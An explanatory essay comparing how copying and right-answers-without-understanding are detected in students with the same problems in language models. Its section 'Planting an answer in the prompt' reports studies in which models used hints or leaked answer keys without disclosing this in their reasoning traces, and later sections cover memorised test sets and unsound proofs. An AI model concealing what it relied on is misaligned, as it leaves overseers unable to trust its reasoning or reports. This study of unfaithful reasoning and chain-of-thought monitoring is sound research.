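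In an anonymous survey, MIT students reported about a third less copying than Palazzo and colleagues had detected. They also reported copying written homework almost twice as often as online homework. Students would normally show their working on written homework, so having to write it out did not seem to deter copying. This comparison relies on the students' own accounts because only online answers were logged and timed. Showing working may even have made copying harder to detect, if a page of someone else's algebra looked more convincing than a bare answer.

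Over the following years, detected copying fell from about 11% of online problems to less than 3%. MIT had made three changes, none of which involved reading students' solutions more closely: it moved the mechanics course from large lectures to smaller, more interactive classes, replaced pass/no-record marking with grades in the second course, and changed the tutor's interface to make copying harder.

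### Fast answers from honest students

Response time is weaker evidence of copying when students have a good reason to guess. *Measuring the level of homework answer copying during COVID-19 induced remote instruction* (Chen, 2022) studied 26 multiple-choice assignments in a physics course at the University of Central Florida. The course's software made students attempt each assignment before they could see the teaching material and allowed them five attempts, so they lost little by guessing quickly.

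At the end of the semester, Chen asked students whether they had done the homework by themselves, and 33 said they had done all of it alone. Nine others named the parts they had help with, and Chen left them out of the comparison for those parts. Chen estimated a separate time limit for each assignment from the spread of times. If many of the other students were copying, they should have had more very short attempts than those who said they worked alone.

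On first attempts, this was true of only 2 assignments out of 26. On the last assignment of the semester, 51% of the other students' first attempts were very short, but so were 27% of the attempts by students who said they worked alone. A teacher who treated short attempts as copying would have made many false accusations. The MIT case was stronger because students had to type in most answers as formulas or numbers, and a fast guess would rarely have been right.

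Chen concluded that rapid copying was uncommon. That may be true, but the group of honest students was small and self-identified, and the MIT survey suggests that students underreport copying. Neither method could detect a student who waited 15 minutes before entering a friend's answer.

### Shared wrong answers

If two students both give the right answer, they may simply both know it. If they give the same unusual wrong answer, copying is a more natural explanation. Statisticians have developed more than twenty procedures for deciding when two sets of multiple-choice answers match too often. One of the best known is omega, which the testing researcher James Wollack introduced in 1997:

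ω = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

To get the expected number of matches, the examiner estimates the probability that the suspected copier, working alone, would have chosen the other student's answer to each question, then adds up these probabilities. *Wollack Omega*, a guide from a testing-software company, points out that the calculation uses right answers as well as wrong ones. Shared wrong answers have more influence on the result, however.

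Suppose that Ana gets 30 questions right on a 40-question test, and an examiner suspects Ben, a weaker student, of copying from her. For each of Ana's 30 right answers, Ben has a 0.6 chance of giving the same answer without copying. For each of her 10 wrong answers, he has a 0.2 chance of choosing the same wrong option. Then

expected matches = 30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 20

standard deviation = √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8) = √8.8 ≈ 2.97

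Ben's answers match 22 of Ana's right answers and 8 of her wrong ones, 30 in all, so ω = (30 − 20) ÷ 2.97 ≈ 3.4. The shared wrong answers are only about a quarter of all matches, but they make up six of the ten matches above the expected 20.

A common cutoff for omega is 3.09, which an honest student would exceed about once in 1,000 comparisons. Ben's omega is above that cutoff, but the chance that he is innocent depends on how many comparisons the examiner made and how common copying is, so it could be higher than 1 in 1,000.

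*Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* covers 7,403 examinations at the University of Porto, in courses that averaged 247 examinees. If 247 students sat one exam together, there would be 247 × 246 ÷ 2 = 30,381 pairs to compare. A test that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 pairs would flag about 30 on average even if nobody had copied. If one pair had copied and the test caught them, they would be one of about 31 pairs under suspicion.

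The Porto researchers used a different similarity index, with an adjustment for the number of pairs called the Šidák correction. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 5% across m independent comparisons, the correction sets the error rate for each comparison at

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/m)

For 30,381 pairs, this is about 1 in 590,000, which would raise the cutoff for omega to roughly 4.65. Ben would need 34 matches to exceed it, so he would no longer be flagged. The higher cutoff would also miss many real copiers, especially those who copied only a few answers.

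Even a very high value doesn't prove copying. Two friends who revised from the same faulty notes could honestly give many of the same wrong answers. RDocumentation's guide to a software package that calculates these statistics warns against using them as the only evidence of copying, particularly in general screening. A high omega is much more persuasive if someone saw Ben looking at Ana's paper, because the examiner then has one pair to test and a reason to test it.

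Written working is harder to treat in this way because there is no fixed list of options for calculating how many matches to expect. Students who learned a method from the same teacher may write almost identical lines, so an odd mistake they share is more informative. If two students both add 12 and 7, double the result and get 36 instead of 38, a teacher has reason to check whether they sat near each other.

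### Whether markers notice

Markers might also notice that a piece of work doesn't sound like a student's own. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments. The researchers had bought six of them from websites that write assignments for students. The markers identified the bought work 62% of the time and cleared genuine work 96% of the time.

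This was a small pilot, and the markers knew to look for bought work. Even at that accuracy, false accusations would be a problem. In a class of 100 where five students had bought their assignments, markers would catch about three of them and wrongly accuse about four of the other 95.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested markers who had no such warning. They submitted exam answers written entirely by GPT-4, then a leading language model, under the names of 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. The exams were unsupervised and consisted of short answers and essays. Markers failed to flag 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real students' work.

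The study is dated, since GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it involved prose instead of mathematical working. But it's hard to see why better models would make the markers' task easier, and a standard derivation has even less personal style than an essay.

### Homework and exams since ChatGPT

Students who copied at MIT took about three weeks to find a well-informed friend to copy from. A chatbot gives every student a similar source right away, and it can also write out the steps. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, December 2025) compared students' homework with their supervised exams at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. In Business Calculus, one class did its homework online, while another handed in handwritten solutions to the same problem sets for a teaching assistant to grade.

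| | Homework average | Midterm average | Final exam average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus, online homework | 98.5 | 90.4 | 73.4 |
| Business Calculus, handwritten homework | 96.6 | 91.1 | 75.7 |
| Calculus III, class A, online homework | 99.1 | 81.6 | 57.3 |
| Calculus III, class B, online homework | 97.1 | 82.5 | 52.7 |

The gap between homework and final exam scores was almost as large in the handwritten class as in the online class. Wang and colleagues concluded that paper homework is no more resistant to AI than online homework, since a student can copy out a chatbot's steps by hand. The comparison had only one class of about 50 students in each format, so it couldn't rule out a modest benefit from handwriting.

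Their broader claim, that the gaps show students using AI to do their mathematics, is less well supported. All the data come from 2025, so they can't show how large the gaps were before chatbots. Homework is usually easier than a final exam, and students have more time for it. The midterms were supervised too, yet the Business Calculus classes averaged about 90 on them. In Linear Algebra, final exam averages ranged from 58 to 79 when the exam emphasised computation and from 49 to 51 when it emphasised concepts, although homework averages stayed above 90 in both semesters. The students' weakness with concepts could have gone unnoticed until the final because they used AI on the homework or because the homework never tested concepts.

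Evidence from before and after ChatGPT's release is more convincing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating an on-screen graph. A general change in students' ability or motivation should affect both kinds of problem.

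After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell steadily compared with time on graph problems. By the third quarter of 2025, the relative decline was 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. There was no detectable change among Grade 5 students, who probably had less freedom to use a chatbot.

To check whether students had actually become faster at solving word problems, the researchers examined 12.2 million response times from an ALEKS test that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it at home. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems at home, but didn't fall under supervision.

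Students usually take the placement test once, practise on the platform, and then take it again, so the test also provided evidence about learning. On questions the software assigned at random in supervised retakes, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had an 80% chance of success would drop to 75%. In unsupervised retakes, the odds rose by 85%. An instructor who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought students were getting better at word problems.

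The 25% figure comes from 6,698 answers and has a wide plausible range, from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the practice times and placement results came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers worked for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would shorten the time students spent on word problems only when nobody was watching, and push unsupervised and supervised scores in opposite directions. The method will be harder to repeat because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a browser.

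Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, identified AI users from students' own reports. They asked 26,811 students in one Chinese county when they had started using AI, then compared changes in users' results with changes in the results of students who had never used it. Six to ten months after starting, users' homework scores were 18% higher and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores on closed-book monthly exams were 20% lower.

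The losses were concentrated among students who did their homework unusually fast. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% averaged less than 50 minutes per assignment, which non-users rarely did. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes got higher homework scores than non-users who took equally long, and did about as well on exams. So using AI was not in itself a sign that a student had stopped learning.

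Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores tended to do worse on exams. In this group, better homework was evidence against the student having understood it. The estimated exam loss, 1.4 standard deviations, is remarkably large, and students already losing interest in school may have been more likely to start using AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had similar results beforehand, and that only five non-users had a comparable fall within six months.

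### Planting an answer in the prompt

Researchers can give a language model an answer to copy, then check whether the reasoning trace discloses that the model used it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models this way, using multiple-choice questions posed once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. In some versions, the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option. In others, the prompt contained what looked like the answer key, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

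The researchers looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint. They counted a trace as unfaithful if it didn't mention relying on the hint. Models sometimes change their answers between attempts anyway, so the researchers also corrected for switches that the hint didn't cause. Like omega, their correction compares the observed matches with the number expected by chance.

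For example, suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and is then given a hint that points to a different option on each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the other two options on 4. Random switching therefore accounts for about 2 switches per option, so the hint probably caused the other 28 switches to the hinted option. If 7 traces acknowledge the hint, the model disclosed it in 7 ÷ 28 = 25% of cases.

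Anthropic found the same average for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model of the time, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. Both models acknowledged them less often on harder questions. The remaining traces would have looked like ordinary solutions to a reader, and a process reward model could have approved every step in some of them.

In this experiment, researchers can remove the source by giving the same model the same question without the hint. They can repeat this as many times as they like because the model has no memory of earlier attempts. A teacher can't do this with a student, who will remember the answer. Removing the source is therefore the most reliable of these methods for models, provided that researchers know what the source is. In a real task, the hint may be somewhere in thousands of lines of code, and nobody may think to remove it.

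Response time, by contrast, is a poor sign of copying in models. The nearest equivalent is the length of the trace, and in Anthropic's experiment the traces that left out a hint the model had used were longer on average than those that acknowledged it (about 2,060 tokens versus 1,440 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). MIT's quick responders were detectable because copying saved them time and they had no reason to hide it. A model has no deadline, and its training may have taught it to write at length even when it doesn't need to. Cutting the trace short, as Yu and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

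How often a model's output mentions a hint it used depends heavily on the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue such as a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that hadn't been trained to reason at length. These percentages are best read as specific to the models and cues tested, and all of the models are now old.

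METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised a more basic objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), which was that Anthropic's hints were so easy that a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps to decode, the models' traces almost always showed the decoding. Likewise, a student can copy "152" from a neighbour without writing any working, but would need some rough paper if the neighbour had written it in code. This is encouraging for monitoring complicated forms of cheating but much less so for simple ones, since a model that finds an answer key can copy from it without any working.

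### Test problems in the training data

A model's training data may also have included the test problem, since many test sets and their solutions are freely available on the internet. Researchers call a test contaminated if its problems were in the training data.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each problem's text. They used MATH-500, the set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out for their comparison of process and outcome supervision. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, reproduced the missing 40% word for word on 54.6% of these problems and gave the correct final answer on 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, reproduced the missing text on 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed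 none of the questions.

Nobody could work out the answer to a question whose second half was missing, so the Qwen model must have memorized something. It may have memorized only the rest of the question and then solved the problem properly, just as a student who has seen an exam paper in advance might still do the mathematics. Either way, the score doesn't show how the model would do on problems it hasn't seen, and valid steps in its working add little evidence, because the training data may have included those too.

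Several groups had reported that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when their training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Accurate rewards improved performance, but random ones did not reliably do so. They concluded that the earlier gains had probably come from drawing out answers the models had memorised from contaminated tests.

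Testing a model on new problems is the closest thing to giving it a supervised exam, because a researcher can cut off its internet access but it still has whatever it memorised in training. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, the word problems that Uesato and colleagues had used. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the day showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems also tended to show larger drops.

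The researchers matched the difficulty of the two sets, so this comparison is fairer than comparing homework with a final exam. It is also easier than supervising students, since researchers can give a model both tests whenever they like. Altered versions of old problems serve a similar purpose, but they raise the separate question of whether the model has learned a method by rote.

Shared errors are much harder to interpret in models than in students. Omega works only if an examiner can estimate how often two people would choose the same wrong answer without copying. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random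 among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. An examiner who applied omega to these models without allowing for their shared training text would accuse nearly all of them of copying.

Shared errors can still reveal copying when they come from mistakes that published tests sometimes contain in their answer keys. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably been exposed to it, particularly if the model's own working leads to a different answer. This check works only on tests with such mistakes, and only until someone corrects them. New problems are also useful only for a limited time, because once researchers publish them, they can end up in the next model's training data.

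## Correct answers reached without understanding

Even without copying, students can reach a right answer for the wrong reason. Multiple-choice tests make this hard to notice because students don't show their work. The Force Concept Inventory, one of the most widely used multiple-choice tests in physics teaching, has 30 questions on Newton's laws of motion. Each has five options, and the wrong ones reflect common misconceptions.

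When the developers of the Force Concept Inventory interviewed students, they found that false positives, or correct answers reached without understanding, were "fairly common". They advised teachers to treat scores below about 80% as an upper limit on a student's understanding, but didn't estimate how far below the score a typical student's understanding was. In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) set out to measure that difference.

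### The ball on a string

Question 7 shows a steel ball on a string, swinging in a horizontal circle. The string breaks, and the student has to choose the path the ball then follows, as seen from above. The right answer is a straight line in the direction the ball was moving when the string broke, because no horizontal force acts on the ball any longer.

In earlier interviews with 16 Japanese students, some had chosen this path because they thought that a force was still acting on the ball after the string broke, and that the ball moved in the direction of that force. The question should expose this misconception, but students who hold it can still choose the right option.

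Yasuda and colleagues therefore wrote a subquestion for each idea that a student needs. One asks for the direction of the force on the ball just after the string breaks, and the other for the direction of its velocity. Students chose from eight directions, or wrote 9 if the quantity was zero or had no horizontal direction. The answers sort students into four groups:

| | Both subquestions right | At least one subquestion wrong |
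|---|---|---|
| Question 7 right | True positive | False positive |
| Question 7 wrong | False negative | True negative |

A student who wrongly thinks a force is pushing the ball along still gets the velocity right, so their correct answer to question 7 counts as a false positive.

The researchers did the same for three other questions. Question 6 resembles question 7. In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and students compare the forces the vehicles exert on each other. These forces are equal by Newton's third law, but some students had said they were equal because the speed was constant, confusing them with balanced forces on a single object. Question 5, which had four subquestions, asks which forces act on a ball moving through a passage. It served as a comparison because the interviews had revealed no clearly wrong reasoning behind correct answers to it.

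In 2015 and 2017, 1,145 students at four Japanese universities took the extended test at the start of their physics courses, and 1,110 of them gave usable answers. For students with a given total score, the researchers calculated

false-positive rate = share who got the question right − share who also got every subquestion right

Of all students who scored 15 out of 30, 11% gave a false positive on question 5, 57% on question 6, 62% on question 7 and 55% on question 16. On question 7, that 62% chose the ball's correct path and then missed a subquestion. At most the other 38% could have chosen it with understanding, so at least 62% of the correct answers to question 7 were false positives.

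The four rates add up to 1.85 points, or about 12% of a score of 15. The proportion was about 16% for students who scored 10, 12% for those who scored 19, and 2% for those with full marks. Yasuda and colleagues summarise that these four questions alone inflate the scores of students in the middle of the range by roughly 10%.

The other 26 questions must add something, but how much is much less clear. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues (2017) used question 5 and the answers of 500 students to estimate the effect of these questions, and concluded that the true score can be less than half the raw score. That estimate depends on one question being representative of all 26, so the 10% figure is safer.

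### What a missed subquestion means

This method classifies a student as not understanding if they get even one subquestion wrong. Other physics educators have made the same choice. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) describes a scoring scheme for another mechanics test in which students get credit for some groups of three questions only if they answer all three correctly.

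This is harsh on students who make slips. A student who understands the physics and answers each subquestion correctly 90% of the time will miss at least one of two subquestions 19% of the time, and at least one of four 34% of the time. If slips explained most of the false positives, question 5 should have had the most, but it had by far the fewest. This isn't conclusive, because a question that few students get right can produce fewer false positives. Still, the results fit the wrong reasoning from the interviews better than they fit carelessness.

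A student can also guess both subquestions correctly, or answer them correctly from another misconception, and the method will wrongly count this as understanding. Yasuda and colleagues expected these errors to outweigh the slips, so they considered their estimate conservative.

They also ignored false negatives on the original questions, because the test's developers had put the rate below 10%. Ignoring them may be reasonable for a carefully developed test, but the rate isn't that low for multiple-choice questions in general. *Complement or Contamination* describes a Swedish national evaluation in which about one student in five correctly answered a question about gas in a piston. When another researcher asked 20 students the question in person, with objects such as a bicycle pump available, almost all could answer it. The extra help makes the comparison unfair, but several of these students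 gave a right answer aloud and still ticked the wrong box.

### How a score can rank students well and describe them badly

Physics instructors at the University of Illinois got much more reassuring results from their own multiple-choice exams. Scott, Stelzer and Gladding (2006), in *Evaluating multiple-choice exams in large introductory physics courses*, ranked a group of students separately by multiple-choice score, by instructors' grading of their written explanations, and by interview. The multiple-choice ranking correlated at more than 0.94 with the ranking by explanations and at about 0.94 with the ranking by interviews, where 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty in a student's total exam score for the semester was about 3%, less than a third of a letter grade.

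These results are compatible with the Japanese ones because a correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high. If every student had two undeserved points, their order would stay exactly the same. The real inflation varies with the score, but taking it away still leaves the averages in order:

| Score on the test | Average false positives on the four questions | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
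| 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| 19 | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 29.4 |

A long test can also rank students well even when each answer is weak evidence of what a student understands. Liu, Lee and Linn (2011), in *An Investigation of Explanation Multiple-Choice Items in Science Assessment*, gave 794 American middle-school students ten multiple-choice questions and had them explain half of their answers in writing. The average correlation between the answer to a question and its explanation was only 0.35. On one question, 92% of the students who had to explain their answer chose the right option, but the correlation was 0.13.

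Suppose that a class takes k multiple-choice questions and writes k explanations, and that any two of these items have a correlation of c. Then the correlation between the two total scores is

kc ÷ [1 + (k − 1)c]

With c = 0.35, this is 0.35 for one question and 0.94 for 30. The match with the Illinois figure is a coincidence, and answers to different questions usually correlate less than two parts of the same question do. But even with c = 0.2, 30 questions would give 0.88, because lucky guesses and slips tend to cancel out over a long test.

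Errors in multiple-choice scores don't cancel out for a teacher who wants to know whether one student understands one idea. *Complement or Contamination* cites a study in which 70% of students correctly answered a question on Newton's third law, but only a quarter of those, fewer than one in five of all the students, had reasoned from the law. An instructor could reasonably use multiple-choice scores to assign course grades, but shouldn't skip a lesson on Newton's third law because most of the class got that question right.

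### Right answers and faulty proofs from language models

Graders can use subquestions to test a student's understanding without reading the student's working. Researchers studying language models have mostly examined the model's working to see whether it supports the answer.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of invalid working that ends in a right answer. Some are coincidences. If a problem asks for m + n, a solution that finds 9 and 20 gives the same answer as one that finds 7 and 22. Others are "miracle steps". In one solution, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and on the next line wrote the correct answer, 73, which didn't follow from the equation.

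Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often right answers came with unsound steps. They commissioned 200 new problems from International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and called the test IneqMath. In some problems, the model has to find the best constant in an inequality. A very easy example would be to find the largest C for which

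a + b ≥ C√(ab)

for all positive a and b. Someone could try a few numbers. When a and b are both 1, the left side is 2 times √(ab). With 1 and 4 it is 2.5 times as large, and with 1 and 9 about 3.3 times. It seems never to go below 2, and C = 2 is correct, but a few examples prove nothing. The proof is that (√a − √b)² can't be negative, and expanding it gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

One language model judged the final answers, and four others each looked for one kind of flaw: generalising from examples, leaving gaps in the argument, rounding numbers that should be exact, or miscalculating. A solution passed only if all five judges approved it.

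| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all steps approved | Share of right answers with all steps approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Across the models tested, the judges found gaps in 85% of solutions on average, unjustified generalisation in 60% and miscalculations in 7%. The test requires the model to justify its steps, so a gap can be a true statement left unjustified, and the last column of the table exaggerates how often the steps were wrong. The judges also made mistakes. The one that checked calculations agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, though the other three step judges agreed 91% to 96% of the time.

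Final answers didn't even rank these models well. Grok 3 mini gave the most correct answers, but o3 wrote the most solutions that passed every judge. A 10,000-token limit on each response probably lowered o3's answer score, but the reversal is still a reason not to assume that the Illinois result applies to models. Students in one course have had much the same teaching, whereas developers train their models differently, and some may reward final answers more heavily than others.

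### From failed proofs to nearly perfect ones

Some tests require complete proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, so the solutions could not have been in most of the models' training data. Experienced competition mathematicians graded four attempts at each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. In competitions graded only on a numerical answer, leading models of the time did about as well as top human contestants.

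This gap isn't a false-positive rate, because the Olympiad problems were harder and most had no final answer. But the graders saw cases where models generalized from a pattern in small cases without proving it, which is often good enough when only the answer counts. The models also claimed to have solved the problem almost every time, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

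The final answer was sometimes worse than the reasoning. On a problem that asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that they were the even numbers, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a single boxed answer. A grader who checked only the boxed answer would have missed that the model had found the correct set.

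Models have improved a lot since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 Olympiad proofs and averaged 92% on competitions that check only answers, so it showed no sign of being worse at proofs. Weaker models did worse on proofs, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 78% on the answer-only competitions and 47% on the Olympiad. The two kinds of competition used different problems, so these figures can't show how many of Opus 4.6's right answers came from invalid steps.

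The same researchers also took theorems from recent papers, altered them so that they were false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. This method detects invalid reasoning without anyone having to find the error, because any "proof" of a false statement must contain one. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the Olympiad, so a model can be very good at proving true statements and still write convincing proofs of false ones.

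Research problems are harder to grade. In June 2026, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that expert graders spent two days checking AI-written proofs for ten such problems. The best system got six or seven essentially right, but the models also produced a lot of flawed work that the experts had to sort through.

### Why the mismatch is rare in some tasks and common in others

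Estimates of how often right answers have bad reasoning vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports rates of 50% to 69% for three small models, averaged over three sets of questions, and 44% to 63% on grade-school mathematics alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that such cases were extremely rare on MATH-500, which has harder problems. The two studies used different models and different standards. The small-model study counted a reasoning trace as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the researchers' own scale, while Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a correct one.

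Wang and colleagues also tested models that judge which of two responses is better and write a critique explaining why. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose the right response, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained for such judgements. In one example, a model compared two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the better one for its structure and called both factually correct, but a human reviewer had preferred the same one because the other contained historical errors.

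The researchers explain the difference by the number of possible answers. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on a share s of questions and guesses among m equally likely answers on the rest. The share of its right answers that are lucky guesses is then

[(1 − s) ÷ m] ÷ [s + (1 − s) ÷ m]

If s is 0.6, this comes to 25% with two possible answers, 12% with five and 0.07% with 1,000. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a similar pattern when models judge whether a proof is correct, a question that also has only two possible answers. The models did very well when they could guess, and much worse when they had to justify their verdict in detail.

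Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. At least 62% of the mid-level students' correct answers to question 7 were false positives, far more than guessing among five options would produce, because a specific misconception led students to the right option. In IneqMath, the problems that ask for a constant have unlimited possible answers, while the others offer six options. Yet on average, about 9% of right answers to the constant problems came with fully approved steps, compared with 14% for the multiple-choice problems. Trying a few numbers often finds the right constant, even though the method is unsound. The rate of false positives depends on how many unsound methods lead to the right answer, and a large number of possible answers rules out only blind guessing.

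The mismatch may also be rare on MATH-500 partly because some models had memorised its problems and could have reproduced valid steps along with the right answers.

The figures for the preference judgements may be too high. Wang and colleagues compared each critique with a human reviewer's main points, so a model that gave a different but sensible reason could have failed.

### When checking steps is worth it

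When developers can already check the final answer, checking the steps as well helps only if a fair number of right answers have bad steps. Suppose that a checker catches 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Among 100 solutions with right answers, the results would be:

| Flawed solutions among the 100 | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
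| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 24 | 7 |

In the first case, the checker mostly rejects good work, while in the second it considerably improves the remaining set. A real process reward model may do worse, given the tendency to overcredit wrong steps. Process supervision is therefore more useful for preference judgements, multiple-choice questions and problems that can be solved by spotting patterns than for calculations with distinctive answers. It is also useful for proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

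Steps are often hardest to check where checking would help most. On 49 preference judgements that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 73% accurate when it judged critiques directly and 92% when it compared them with the main points of a human critique. The researchers then trained two small models with a bonus for critiques that resembled the human ones, given only if the model had also chosen the right response. Both did better than when they were rewarded only for the right choice. But most preference datasets don't include human critiques, so someone has to write them. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the bonus where there was no human critique.

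### Writing subquestions for a model

Another option is to test a model with subquestions. *A Methodology for Generating Subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) bases its subquestions on interviews with students and on the ideas each original question was meant to test. Researchers could collect many of a model's solutions to similar problems, look for recurring mistakes, and write questions that those mistakes would cause it to get wrong. They could also turn the claims in a single trace into questions, much as programming teachers can generate questions from a student's own code.

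Some of this would be easier with models than with students. Yasuda and colleagues placed their subquestions before or after the main test to avoid giving hints, and told students not to go back. A researcher can put each subquestion to a model in a new conversation, where it can't see the original problem, and can repeat it. A student's single wrong answer could be a slip or a misunderstanding, but a model that answers the same subquestion correctly 19 times out of 20 probably just slipped once.

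Liu and colleagues had students choose explanations from a list for the answers they didn't explain in writing. Students picked an explanation that fitted their answer at least 80% of the time when the answer and its matching explanation shared key words, and 52% to 65% of the time when the two didn't. Some students may have just matched the words. A model could do the same, so the listed explanations would need careful wording.

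IneqMath's step judges show that dividing up the grading can help. A single judge that looked for every flaw at once agreed poorly with human graders, while the specialised judges were mostly reliable. But those judges read the solution, whereas subquestions would test what the model knows apart from it. For the easy inequality, a subquestion might ask the model to write a + b − 2√(ab) as a square. Almost any recent model could do this, even one that had found C = 2 by trying numbers. A right answer therefore wouldn't show that the model had used the idea to solve the problem, though a wrong answer would be good evidence that it lacked an idea it needed.

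## Reasoning written after the answer is chosen

A student can miss a problem because they lack the knowledge it requires, or because they have the knowledge but don't use it. Physics education researchers use paired questions to tell these failures apart. Students first answer a screening question, which checks that they have the relevant knowledge. They then answer a target question that requires the same knowledge but also contains something that suggests a wrong answer. If a student answers the screening question correctly but misses the target question, a lack of knowledge is probably not the cause.

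Mila Kryjevskaia and two colleagues published one such pair in 2014, and Kellar (2025), in *Helping Students Recognize and Resolve Reasoning Inconsistencies*, describes it in detail. It concerns two springs joined end to end. A hand flicks the free end of the left spring up and down, which sends a single hump, or pulse, along it and on into the right spring. In a second experiment, the pulse on the left spring is twice as wide, although the hand took the same time and the tension is the same. The width depends on how fast the pulse travels and how long the hand takes to make it:

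width = speed × time = √(F/μ) × t

Here F is the tension and μ is the spring's mass per metre. The screening question is what changed between the experiments. Since the time is the same, the speed must have doubled, so the left spring must have been replaced by one with a quarter of the mass per metre. The target question is how the pulse's width in the right spring compares in the two experiments. Neither the right spring nor the time has changed, so the width is the same. But it is tempting to think that a wider pulse in the left spring produces a wider pulse in the right one.

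Of 169 students, 75% passed the screening question, and 31% of those then missed the target question. Most of those who missed it argued that the wider pulse on the left would affect the one on the right. They had just used the right principle on the screening question but didn't apply it when a more obvious answer was available. Kryjevskaia and colleagues concluded that students often form a first impression of the answer and then look for an argument to support it, using what they know selectively.

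Kellar gave the same pair of questions to 1,223 students at the University of Washington. 51% passed the screening question, and 47% of those got the target question wrong. The original students had answered in an exam, where their explanations counted. Kellar's students answered in online quizzes that gave credit for taking part, before their small-group classes on the topic, so it isn't surprising that they did worse.

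Kellar also checked whether the screening question identifies students who have the relevant knowledge. Of the 600 students who failed it, 102 still got the target right, perhaps by guessing. More seriously, about a third of the students who passed it missed at least one of a set of closely related questions, even though those questions had no tempting wrong answer. Some of the 47% may therefore have lacked the knowledge.

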